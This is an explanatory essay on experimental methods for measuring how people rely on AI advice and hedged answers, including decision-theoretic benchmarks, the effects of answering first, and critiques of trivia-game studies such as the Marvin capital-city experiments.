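A participant may answer dozens of questions but provide only a few cases for the relative measures. In the hotel review experiment, the AI was right on 8 of each person's 16 reviews, and people judging alone were right a little more than half the time. Relative AI reliance was therefore calculated from three or four reviews for a typical participant, and one more switch could raise that person's score by 25 percentage points or more. Even person A's 12 out of 15 for self-reliance is compatible with a true rate from about 55 to 93 percent.

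Averaging over many participants helps, but the results often remain imprecise. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they only pointed to features of the case. The estimated difference ranged from 0.3 to 32.9 percent, so it could be negligible or large. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), one analysis used the 206 trials in which 27 participants first disagreed with the AI, an average of fewer than eight per person. It found no evidence that the link between people's confidence and their reliance differed between two kinds of support, but the data were consistent with a sizable difference in either direction.

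The problem gets worse as AI systems improve. An assistant that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly leaves at most five on which a participant can show self-reliance, and fewer if the participant also gets some of those wrong. Researchers then have to ask far more questions or choose ones that the AI gets wrong.

The cases that Schemmer and colleagues leave out can matter too. Suppose a woman wrongly believes that two of her medicines are safe to take together, and an assistant wrongly confirms it. She may accept a plain answer, while "I'm not sure, but" might lead her to ask a pharmacist. Prompting that check is one of the most useful things a hedge could do, but it would not affect the switch fraction or either relative measure, because she and the assistant agreed from the start. An experiment on hedges should therefore also report how often people corrected a mistake they shared with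 the AI, and whether they checked the AI's answer.

### Answering first changes what people do next

A more basic difficulty is that asking for a first answer may change how people respond to the advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's assessment.

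The radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91 percent of findings when they saw its assessment immediately and on 89 percent when they answered first. The difference looks small because the AI marked only 11 percent of findings as present, so most of the agreement was on absent findings. When the AI marked a finding as present, the radiologists reported it 71 percent of the time if they saw the assessment immediately and 65 percent of the time if they answered first. The evidence is modest because the study had so few participants, and the researchers used a more lenient significance threshold than usual.

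The eight radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's assessment revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5 percent of the cases in which they had initially disagreed with the AI. The AI seems to have had more influence on the group that saw its assessment before making up their minds, which the revision count alone would miss. Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier research on why people resist reversing a decision. Among other reasons, reopening finished work takes effort, and people tend to favor evidence for what they already believe.

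On findings where the researchers expected radiologists to agree most, less influence from the AI went with lower accuracy when the AI was right and higher accuracy when it was wrong. Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's assessment were 94 percent accurate when the AI was right, compared with 96 percent for those who saw it immediately. When the AI was wrong, they were 66 percent accurate, compared with 62 percent. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) describes the same trade-off, in which making people think before they see a recommendation may reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

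Some researchers ask for a first answer because it changes behavior. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had people look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI that was right about 75 percent of the time suggested what to replace. Three versions of the task were meant to make people think for themselves. In one, they had to answer before seeing the suggestion. In another, they had to click a button to see it, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. In two other versions, the suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation, and one of these also showed a confidence percentage when the AI was uncertain.

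When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 48 percent of the time in the three versions that encouraged thinking and 64 percent of the time in the two that showed the suggestion immediately. Asking for a first answer to measure overreliance may therefore also reduce it. The three versions that encouraged thinking did not differ significantly from one another, so the result doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait. Adding the confidence percentage also made no significant difference.

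Fogliato and colleagues mention an earlier experiment of their own in which the order made no detectable difference. But trying a problem alone first can also affect how people use a chatbot, not just whether they accept its answer. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), 130 people solved brain teasers, some of them with ChatGPT. Those who first had to try alone sent it more prompts and did better than those who had it from the start.

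The two designs may therefore give different results for the same hedge. If people who have already answered seldom switch even when the advice has no hedge, adding one can't reduce switching much. The same hedge could have a larger effect on people who have not yet answered.

### People who ask because they don't know

Schemmer and colleagues concede that asking for a first answer "changes the task itself" and call their measurement an approximation of real behavior. How close the approximation is depends on the setting. The two-answer design closely matches the job of a radiologist who must record a diagnosis before opening the AI's. It matches chatbot use much less well, because people usually ask an assistant something when they don't know the answer or don't want to work it out, and they rarely write down a guess first. People also sometimes get AI advice without asking for it. As Marcoccia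 and colleagues point out, search engines increasingly show AI summaries by default, and software at work or school may display a recommendation before users have formed a judgment.

When an experiment forces someone with no opinion to answer first, the first answer may be a random guess. If that guess differs from the AI's answer and the person then takes the AI's answer, the switch fraction goes up, although the person had no opinion to change. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking how confident people are in their first answers or by letting them say "I don't know". But "I don't know" is neither right nor wrong, so it doesn't fit any of the eight combinations.

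Many requests also have no single right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly used these measures for classification tasks, in which each case has a fixed answer and the person accepts or rejects the AI's. They add that the output of generative AI often can't be scored this way. The two-answer design can still work in a conversation if the person has a definite decision to make. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) recorded whether participants approved or rejected something before and after they talked to a chatbot, and 38 to 44 percent switched from approval to rejection, depending on the version of the chatbot. The design is harder to apply when someone wants help with a cover letter, because it is less clear what their first answer would be.

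Researchers can estimate participants' first answers without asking for them. Schemmer and colleagues suggest predicting these answers with a model built from the answers of people who work without AI. Participants then see the advice before they answer, as they normally would, but the predictions will be wrong for some of them. Another option is to randomly assign participants to answer only after the advice or both before and after it, and to test the same hedge in both groups. If the hedge changes final answers by about the same amount in each group, asking for a first answer probably hasn't distorted the result much. If it doesn't, the group that answered only after the advice is the better guide to what a chatbot's users will do.

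## When is it right to rely on an uncertain answer?

Most of the measures described so far depend on whether the AI's answer was right, which a person doesn't yet know when deciding whether to use it. Suppose an assistant is right 80 percent of the time, and Dana has no way to tell which of its answers are right. If she accepts 100 answers, about 80 will be right. An outcome-based standard, which judges reliance by whether the answer was right, would count the other 20 or so as overreliance. But each answer was four times as likely to be right as wrong, given what Dana knew. She therefore relied appropriately on all 100 by a decision-theoretic standard, which judges reliance by whether it was the best choice given what the person could know at the time.

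### Judging the outcome or the choice

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls these two standards outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance, and argues for judging the strategy. Fok and Weld ask whether it was inappropriate for a patient to see the best doctor in the world if the result was unlucky. They also imagine two identical loan applications on which an AI gives the same advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the outcome-graded standard, the loan officer should have followed the advice in one case and rejected it in the other, even though the officer could not have told the two cases apart.

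Counting outcomes can also suggest the wrong remedy. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a person follows it on 90 of them without being able to tell which answers are right. On average, they accept 81 right answers and 9 wrong ones, and end up with 82 correct answers. They would have had 90 if they had followed the AI every time. Yet overreliance looks like the problem, because they accepted 90 percent of the wrong answers and rejected only 10 percent of the right ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes this contradiction in published research. People with AI advice often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little, while counts of their individual errors suggest that they rely on it too much.

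The outcome-based standard is still widely used, partly because it is easy to apply. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, measures appropriate reliance by how often lawyers accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses similar measures to test several ways of improving reliance on language models, including highlighting uncertainty. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses the phrase "desirable or helpful" advice rather than correct advice, which extends the standard to requests with no single right answer.

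These rates are useful because they show how many errors get through. A lawyer who files an invented citation is in trouble even if trusting the tool was reasonable. But the rates don't show whether the lawyer judged badly, because that depends on what the lawyer could have known. For this reason, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) holds that any definition of appropriate reliance must account for the limited information people have when they decide.

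### How likely does the answer have to be?

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point and declining to answer earns nothing, much as in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game. If p is the chance that the assistant's answer is right, then:

expected score from relying = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is above zero when p is above one half, so a person who can only rely or decline should use any answer that is more likely right than wrong.

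That rule would be reckless for a question about medicines, where a wrong answer does far more harm than a right one does good. If a right answer gains g points and a wrong one loses l, the threshold becomes l ÷ (g + l). When the loss is nine times the gain, the answer has to be more than 90 percent likely to be right.

People can often check an answer as well. Suppose checking always finds the right answer but costs c points in time and effort. Checking then earns 1 − c for certain, and relying without checking is better when:

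2p − 1 > 1 − c, which means p > 1 − c/2

If a check deducts 0.1 points, skipping it makes sense only when the answer is more than 95 percent likely to be right. If a check deducts 0.5 points, the threshold is 75 percent. Once the deduction reaches 1 point, checking is no better than declining, and the threshold is 50 percent again.

Checking can also produce a wrong answer. The no-AI group in Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment mostly searched the web and got only about 74 percent of the questions right. Suppose a check finds the right answer with probability r, and a person loses c points by checking and then accepts the result. Relying on the AI is better when its probability of being right, p, is above r − c/2. With r at 0.74 and c at 0.2, the threshold is 64 percent. Someone who can only check with a mediocre search engine should therefore accept less certain answers than someone who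 can call a pharmacist.

A hedge is useful only when it moves the chance of being right across the person's threshold for relying on an answer without checking it. Suppose a hedge tells people that an answer is 85 percent likely to be right, when the assistant's answers are usually 97 percent likely to be right. Someone whose threshold is 95 percent should now check, while someone whose threshold is 75 percent should carry on without checking. If they do, both respond correctly, but an experimenter who counts only changes in behavior would record an effect only for the first. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) lists the considerations that may determine what people should do with information about how well supported a recommendation is, including the stakes, whether the decision can be reversed, how difficult verification is and access to outside expertise.

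*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tells language models how reliable their partners are and what each action costs, details that few experiments on people spell out. In each scenario, the model then chooses three times among actions such as delegating, verifying or taking over. The researchers compute the lowest-cost course of action in advance and compare the model's choices with it.

### The same reliance, very different accuracy

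The threshold applies to one answer at a time. Over many answers, the share a person follows limits how accurate their decisions can be. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out these limits for yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right more than half the time.

In their example, the AI is right on 7 of 10 questions and the person follows it on 7. If those are the 7 right answers, the person gets all 10 questions right. If the person instead follows all 3 wrong answers and 4 of the right ones, they reject the other 3 right answers and get only 4 questions right. With a reliance rate of 70 percent, accuracy can therefore range from 40 to 100 percent.

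Somebody who can't tell right answers from wrong ones would follow 70 percent of each. They would be correct 49 percent of the time by following right answers (0.7 × 0.7) and 9 percent of the time by rejecting wrong ones (0.3 × 0.3), or 58 percent in total. If a is the share of answers the person follows and q is the share the AI gets right, then:

expected accuracy without discernment = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

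People's accuracy rises with a as long as q is above one half. Anything that makes people follow the AI more often, such as a more confident tone, will then raise their accuracy even if it doesn't help them spot errors. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that researchers who report only accuracy can mistake this gain for better judgment. Conversely, hedges that make people reject answers indiscriminately will lower their accuracy.

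Human judgment can make less difference when the AI is more accurate. If the AI is right 70 percent of the time, people who follow it on less than 40 percent of questions will do worse than the AI alone, however good their judgment. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, that threshold rises to 80 percent. Someone who follows this more accurate AI on 90 percent of questions will score between 80 and 100 percent, a range a third as wide as in the earlier example.

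Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a score for reliance quality, which runs from 0 for the worst accuracy possible at a given reliance rate to 1 for the best. If an AI is right 70 percent of the time, a person who cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones scores 0.3 if they follow 70 percent of its answers but 0.7 if they follow 30 percent. The score can therefore compare people fairly only when they follow the AI about equally often. They also suggest defining overreliance as following the AI more often than it is right. By that definition, Dana overrelies even though she has no better option.

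### Relying too often, or on the wrong answers

Guo and colleagues compare how well people did with the best they could have done given their information. Their framework uses the answer each person gave before seeing the AI's and treats the final decision as a choice between the two. It defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when the two differ. The switch fraction estimates this probability.

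In a hypothetical example, Elena and an assistant disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The assistant gives 60 unhedged answers, of which 48 (80 percent) are right, and 40 hedged answers, of which 16 (40 percent) are right. Elena switches to the assistant's answer on 80 questions, 55 with unhedged answers and 25 with hedged ones. Within each group, she can't tell which answers are right.

| Strategy | Switches | Correct answers, on average |
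|---|---|---|
| Always keep her own answer | 0 | 36 |
| Always switch | 100 | 64 |
| Switch on plain answers only | 60 | 72 |
| Make the best possible 80 switches | 80 | 68 |
| What Elena did | 80 | 64 |

The baseline is the score from always switching or never switching, whichever is higher, and here it is 64 correct answers. The benchmark is 72, the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows how often plain and hedged answers are right and acts on it. Using the available information well can therefore add at most 8 correct answers. The ideal decision-maker switches 60 percent of the time, so this is the appropriate level of reliance, and Elena's 80 percent is too high.

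To find out what her overreliance costs, Guo and colleagues would ask how well an ideal decision-maker could do if forced to switch 80 times. They would switch on all 60 plain answers and on only 20 hedged ones, and score 68. The two kinds of loss are:

reliance loss = (72 − 68) ÷ 8 = 0.5

discrimination loss = (68 − 64) ÷ 8 = 0.5

Reliance loss comes from switching too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from switching in the wrong cases. Elena has large losses of both kinds, and she does no better than if she had ignored the hedges and always switched. Telling her to be generally more skeptical would address only half of her loss. Under the outcome-based standard, even the ideal decision-maker makes 28 errors, accepting 12 wrong answers that had no hedge and rejecting 16 right answers that had one.

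Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, from 2021, Gagan Bansal and others gave crowdworkers multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Explaining the AI's advice did not significantly improve their performance, and Bansal and others suspected overreliance, because explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants relied on the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, with all four versions of the display, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss was discrimination loss, so they needed help in seeing which of the AI's answers to doubt, and being warier of it in general would have gained them little.

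Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two other experiments. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from also hearing the human's opinion, so no display could have made people much better than the AI. In Fogliato and colleagues' earlier experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, answering before seeing the AI's prediction had made no clear difference to accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss.

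The method is harder to apply to long texts than to Elena's example, because almost every question is unique and researchers can't count how often "answers like this one" are right. Guo and colleagues estimate the benchmark in two ways. One treats the experiment's own data as the full truth, so the ideal decision-maker effectively knows each answer. The other groups similar questions and gives a lower benchmark. The main results use the first, which brings back much of the hindsight that the framework was meant to remove. Their conclusions still held with the grouped version, so the finding that discrimination was the bigger problem is more believable than any exact figure for its size.

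### Hedges placed at random

The hedges in Elena's example were informative because the assistant was right half as often when it hedged. If it had hedged at random, its plain and hedged answers would both have been right 64 percent of the time. If Elena had no other information, she would then have done best to ignore the hedges and always switch.

The agreement rate can't distinguish these situations. Suppose Dana's assistant gives 100 answers, gets 80 right, and hedges 20 of the 100. Dana uses none of the hedged answers. A right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point. Suppose also that 8 of the 20 hedged answers are right if the hedges are informative, and 16 are right if the hedges are random.

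| Hedges | What Dana does | Right answers used | Wrong answers used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | Uses every answer | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Informative | Declines hedged answers | 72 | 8 | 64 |
| Random | Declines hedged answers | 64 | 16 | 48 |

Dana uses 20 fewer answers and accepts fewer wrong ones with either kind of hedge. A researcher who reported only agreement and overreliance would count both kinds of hedge as successes, although Dana loses 12 points with the random ones.

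Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, so the lower agreement in the groups that saw hedges doesn't show that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AI was right on exactly half of the yes-or-no questions, so a person who couldn't tell the difference would average 50 percent however often they agreed with it. The higher accuracy with first-person hedges therefore does suggest that people got better at telling the difference, most likely because of the extra searching they reported, since random hedges can't have told them which answers were wrong. A random hedge can work as a general reminder to check, which helps a lot when half of the answers are wrong and a web search is fairly reliable. With an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, the same 6-point drop in agreement would lower accuracy by about 5 points if people rejected more answers at random.

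Placing hedges at random separates the effect of the wording from the difficulty of the question. But it also makes the hedges misleading, which participants have no reason to expect. They tend to read such phrases as information. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 96 percent of the time when it began "I am certain it's", 68 percent of the time when it began "I'm fairly sure it's" and never when it began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". Someone who treats "I'm not sure" as a warning is responding sensibly to what they have read, even if the researchers know the phrase was placed at random.

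Testing whether hedges help people requires at least three randomly assigned groups who see the same answers. One group sees no hedges, another sees hedges where the model is less likely to be right, and the third sees the same number of hedges placed at random. If informative hedges improve decisions more than random ones, people are using the information in them. If both kinds help equally, the hedges are only making people more careful.

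### When an experiment leaves the best choice undefined

Judging people by what they could know makes sense only if they knew enough to work out the best choice. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that most experiments on AI advice don't meet this condition. In their view, researchers can call a decision flawed only if they gave participants everything a perfectly rational person would need to find the best response, including the available actions, the possible states of the world, how the information on the screen relates to those states, and how the researchers will score each response.

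Hullman and colleagues' main example is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights that might run late. Participants start with $10 and lose 50 cents for every mistake. They learn that an AI model predicts delays with 80 percent accuracy and see its confidence in each prediction. But nobody tells them how common delays are or exactly what the confidence figure refers to, so even a perfectly rational participant couldn't work out the chance of a delay. If people who also see explanations follow more of the model's wrong predictions, the researchers may conclude that explanations cause overreliance. Hullman and colleagues argue that the researchers can't know this because they never defined the right amount of reliance.

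To see how common the problem is, they examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021, before today's chatbots. The framework applied to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best response, and 3 of those did so only in some experimental conditions. Only 7 clearly scored answers by the same rule that determined participants' pay. These counts depend on judgment, especially where a paper doesn't report what participants saw. In an earlier draft, which Jessica Hullman described in the 2024 blog post *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making*, the number of studies that gave participants enough information was 6 of 35, also from a sample of 46.

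When an experiment does define the problem, researchers can ask where people go wrong. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four sources of loss. If an assistant hedges an answer, for example, a participant may start with the wrong idea of how often the assistant is right, overlook the hedge, or misjudge how much it lowers the chance that the answer is right. They may also judge that chance correctly but still make the wrong choice, such as using a doubtful answer that would have been easy to check. Each mistake calls for a different fix. Larger type, for instance, would help only participants who overlook the hedge.

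The blog post *In the real world people have goals and beliefs* (Hullman, 2023) responds to several reasons researchers have given for leaving the task loosely defined. Some say participants behave the same whether or not they know how their answers will be scored. Hullman replies that even identical behavior is easier to interpret when everyone knows the goal. Others say real decisions have no single scoring rule, so an experiment without one is more realistic. Hullman replies that people do have goals in real life, but leave them behind when they enter an experiment. If the researchers don't supply a goal, each participant will invent one, and there is no reason to think the resulting mix of goals resembles real life. A third objection is that scoring rules confuse people. Hullman accepts that they can, but thinks one known source of confusion is better than many unknown ones.

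A commenter on that post who studies how people judge probabilities was not persuaded. He had asked people how likely it was that Greece would leave the European Union, that the United Kingdom would, that both would and that at least one would. The laws of probability require the first two figures to have the same sum as the last two, so he could test whether people's judgments were consistent without offering a reward or knowing what would happen. This is a fair counterexample to the idea that evaluating judgments always requires a payoff, though it tests consistency and doesn't show whether anyone should have relied on an answer. Another commenter, on the 2024 post, had studied hospital patients whose condition suddenly worsens. The possible actions range from hanging a bag of fluids to calling an emergency team, and it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise. It may be impossible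 to write a complete list of actions and scores for such work.

Some psychologists also reject a single ideal. *Are Cognitive Biases as Important as they Seem for Data Visualization?* (2025) describes Gerd Gigerenzer's ecological rationality, in which a rule of thumb is good or bad only relative to the environment where people use it. For example, ignoring hedges is sensible if an assistant hedges everything, but dangerous if it hedges only when it is likely to be wrong. Hullman and colleagues don't expect people to be perfectly rational, and they allow other standards if researchers justify them with equal rigor.

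These objections are weaker for experiments on factual questions, where the right answer is known and participants have few possible actions. Participants usually don't know how likely a plain or hedged answer is to be right, or how much they would lose by making an error or by checking. Researchers could tell them, but a participant told that hedged answers are right 40 percent of the time is relying on a number that chatbot users almost never have. Practice questions with feedback are closer to how people learn about an assistant, and Hullman and colleagues accept them as a way of conveying this information, though participants learn only a little from each question.

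Kim and colleagues' experiment showed that first-person hedges had a causal effect, which even a loosely defined experiment can do. But they paid everyone a flat $5, so participants had no stated reason to weigh a wrong answer against the effort of a search. The experiment therefore can't show that participants who accepted a wrong answer without checking decided badly, since saving the effort may have been sensible.

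## Why do so many studies use trivia, and what does trivia leave out?

Trivia questions avoid several of the problems described so far. Each has one right answer that anyone can confirm, so researchers can count errors without hiring a panel of doctors. Participants have only a few possible actions, and a points system can set the penalty for a mistake, which is part of what Hullman and colleagues ask for. Trivia is also quick. Participants in Kim and colleagues' 2024 study answered eight medical questions each, but a person can answer a hundred questions about capital cities in one sitting, so researchers can test dozens of phrases with a small group.

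Hard trivia also makes it easier to separate reliance from prior knowledge. Anyone who knows that Paris is the capital of France will agree with an assistant that says so, however the assistant words it. Few people know that the capital of Palau is Ngerulmud, so a participant who gives that answer after seeing it from an assistant almost certainly got it there. People without AI matched 58 percent of the AI's answers to the yes-or-no medical questions, but for an obscure capital the figure would be close to zero. Participants who can't judge the answer themselves also have only its wording to go on.

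### Marvin and the capital cities

The best example of the design is the game in *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), in which crowdworkers decided whether objects on an imaginary assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers could accept Marvin's recommendation or press a "Compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice lost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. The researchers chose the rule for what counted as defective at random, so workers had no relevant skill and could learn only which objects Marvin got wrong, such as small circles.

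In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Kaitlyn Zhou and three coauthors kept Marvin but replaced the objects with the capital cities that players of the trivia site Sporcle found hardest. Marvin's phrases came from nine 2023 models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. In the first version of the game, 25 people in the United States each saw 106 questions. For each question, they saw only the opening of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

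They relied on Marvin 89 percent of the time when the phrase was confident and just under 10 percent of the time when it was doubtful. They relied on Marvin almost as often, 86 percent of the time, when the answer opened plainly, with a phrase such as "The answer is...". This may be the most useful result in the paper, because most of the answers people got were plain. When the researchers gave the models exam questions without asking how sure they were, only about 5 percent of the answers contained any sign of confidence or doubt. If chatbot users read plain answers as these participants did, they treated nearly all of those models' answers as confident.

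Between the extremes, people disagreed with one another:

| Opening of Marvin's reply | Participants who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm extremely certain it's" | 100% |

The order makes sense, but the individual percentages are imprecise because each participant accounts for 4 percentage points. "I am not confident, maybe it's" appears twice in the full list, once at 0 percent and once at 8 percent, while "I'm not confident, maybe it's" scored 20 percent. The contraction is unlikely to explain that difference. The 28-point gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" may also be partly due to chance.

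### What five misleading answers did

Three further games each had 25 new participants and lasted 50 rounds. This time participants saw Marvin's whole answer and found out after each round whether they had chosen well. They earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for choosing to look the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so someone who always relied on Marvin would finish with the same score as someone who never did. The wrong answers were believable because each was the country's largest city other than the capital.

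In the calibrated game, Marvin always used confident phrases with right answers and doubtful phrases with wrong ones. Participants made the right choice 97 percent of the time, and after about 20 rounds they hardly ever went against Marvin's wording.

The other two games were the same except that five of the first 20 answers broke the pattern. In the overconfident game, Marvin gave five wrong answers in confident language. Participants made the right choice in 76 percent of the early rounds and only 86 percent of the last 30, although the wording was perfectly reliable in those last rounds. In the underconfident game, Marvin gave five right answers in doubtful language. Participants made the right choice in 66 percent of the early rounds and 98 percent of the last 30.

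*Relying on the Unreliable* describes participants in the overconfident game as overreliant because they relied on 81 percent of the early confident answers when only 66 percent were right. That criticism is unfair by the decision-theoretic standard. Relying gained a point if the answer was right and lost a point if it was wrong, so the threshold for relying was 50 percent, well below 66. Someone who relied on every confident answer and declined every doubtful one would have made the right choice in 15 of the first 20 rounds, or 75 percent, and participants averaged 76 percent.

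The drop in the later rounds is better evidence of harm. Nobody had told participants that Marvin's misleading answers were over, so some caution was reasonable, but people in the underconfident game had just as much reason to distrust the wording, and their distrust faded. The scoring may explain the difference. Relying on a confident wrong answer lowered a participant's score, while declining a doubtful right answer took away no points. The paper describes the harms as long-term, but 30 more questions in the same sitting are weak evidence of that.

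It also reports that false confidence changed how people read doubt, with people relying on 9 percent of doubtful answers in the overconfident game and 3 percent in the "control setting". But the paper calls the first version of the game the control, and its own figure for doubtful phrases in that version is 9.5 percent, so there was no increase. The 3 percent fits the calibrated game much better.

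All of these scores exclude the lowest-scoring 20 percent of participants, or about five of every 25. The researchers removed them to get rid of people who were clicking at random. Bansal and colleagues had removed the lowest quarter. Some filter is sensible with paid online participants, but this one selects on the outcome the game measures. A cautious person who looked up every answer would finish with zero points, the same as someone who pressed "rely" 50 times without reading, and either might be dropped. The 97 percent in the calibrated game is therefore partly a result of keeping the people who followed the wording. In the overconfident game, the filter could have hidden some of the damage by removing the participants whom the answers misled most. A check unrelated to the score, such as a question with an obvious answer, would have avoided both problems.

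### The same phrase from different agents

In Rel-A.I., Zhou and colleagues turned the first version of the game into a general test of how context changes the effect of a phrase. They never showed an answer, so that people would have to judge by the wording. They also left out plain statements, reasoning that people nearly always rely on them, so the test omits the most common kind of answer. Each of the three experiments in the 2024 version had 50 participants, who answered 60 or 90 questions.

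One experiment varied how sure the agent usually sounded. Two agents each gave 30 replies, 20 of them moderately confident. The other 10 were highly confident for one agent and doubtful for the other. People relied on the moderate phrases 52 percent of the time with the confident agent and 57 percent with the doubtful one. (The paper's text gives 49 and 54 percent, the same gap.) For the phrase "I'm pretty sure it's...", the difference was 20 points.

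The evidence for the 5-point average is weaker than the paper's enormous test statistic implies, because the test treats 1,000 random resamples of the data as new observations. With enough resamples, almost any difference would pass. A rough calculation from the 1,000 actual judgments per agent suggests that the gap is only just statistically significant by the usual threshold. The result is plausible and agrees with what psychologists have found about human speakers, but the study needs to be repeated with more people.

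Another experiment replaced the geography questions with exam questions in several subjects. People relied on moderate phrases for 58 to 60 percent of questions in college mathematics and abstract algebra, and for 50 to 53 percent in philosophy, world religion and law. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people expect machines to be good at calculation. Participants may also have relied on the agent more in mathematics because the game's alternative, looking up the answer, was worse there. A person can easily look up what "ajiva" means in the Jain religion, but "look it up" is a strange option for a question about whether a polynomial satisfies a certain criterion.

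### The greeting and the 30 percent

The remaining experiment compared an unnamed agent, an agent called Gordon, and a friendlier agent called Marvin that began half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" The greeting raised reliance by only 1.68 percent on average, while reliance differed by 30 percent between people who found the agent more competent and people who found it less competent.

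Only the first number is the effect of a greeting, because the researchers assigned the greetings but not people's opinions of Marvin. Suppose that greetings affect nobody, and that half of the participants are fond of AI while the other half are wary of it. The fond half rely on 65 percent of Marvin's replies and call him competent, while the wary half rely on 35 percent and do not. The data would still show a 30-point gap in reliance between people who call Marvin competent and people who don't. Relying on Marvin could also have raised people's opinions of him. Participants rated him after playing, and someone who has just relied on an agent dozens of times may prefer to think that it was good.

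Perceived competence accounted for 33 percent of the variation in reliance, compared with 7 percent for warmth and 6 percent for how humanlike the agent seemed. Competence therefore predicts reliance well, but this result has the same weakness as the 30 percent figure. The pattern was reversed in the experiment with the confident and doubtful agents, where participants rated the doubtful agent as clearly less competent (2.45 out of 5, against 3.35) but still relied more on its moderate phrases.

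The published version, from April 2025, covers nine studies with 450 participants, and its abstract makes a stronger claim. Zhou and colleagues write there that polite expressions "will cause participants to perceive these models as more competent" and so to rely on them 30 percent more. The 2024 results don't support that wording. To show that perceived competence is the cause, researchers would have to manipulate it, for instance by telling a random half of participants that the agent had done well on an earlier test. The 2024 results suggest that removing "I'm happy to help!" would change reliance very little, but a developer who read only the abstract might expect it to cut reliance by almost a quarter.

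### Looking it up without looking anything up

Choosing between relying on Marvin and looking the answer up is a proxy task, a simple stand-in for the activity researchers care about. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, warned that such tasks can mislead in research on AI systems that explain their decisions. How misleading this one is depends on which parts of the real activity it leaves out.

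Most obviously, the trivia game leaves out the work of looking up an answer. A participant who chooses to look it up clicks a button and moves on to the next question. Outside the game, checking means leaving the conversation, searching, reading and sometimes ending up no wiser. People skip checking for those reasons, so a game that reduces it to one click probably makes them seem more careful than they are. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, however, participants who wanted to check had to open the answer's links or use a built-in Google search.

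The points in the scored games have the opposite effect. A real search for the capital of Vanuatu would almost always succeed, but looking it up in these games earns nothing, so the threshold for relying is only 50 percent. Bansal and colleagues' payments put the threshold at 80 percent, because a mistake cost four times what a success earned. A participant might sensibly rely on "I think it's..." at the 50 percent threshold but not at the 80 percent one. The first version of the Marvin game had no points, so it set no threshold for how sure a participant should be before relying.

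### An answer that nobody can see

When a study hides the AI's answer, participants can't judge it by reading it, which is the most natural way. If an assistant states confidently that a loaf of bread needs a cup of salt, most bakers won't follow the instruction. If it hedges an answer that the reader recognizes as correct, the reader will ignore the hedge. People also react to details that look doubtful but carry no hedge. In the preliminary study for *U-Lens* (2026), participants highlighted the passages in long AI answers that seemed uncertain to them and explained why, which they could not have done if the answers had been hidden.

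Visible answers also give people other clues. In a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. Participants who became more confident said they had seen and checked sources, or had seen ChatGPT give the same answer several times. These clues didn't make them especially good at catching errors, and in 9 of the 13 cases in which ChatGPT was wrong, their final answer agreed with it. A person who is persuaded by a repeated answer or a list of links may pay less attention to a hedge, and a game with one phrase per question can't measure that effect.

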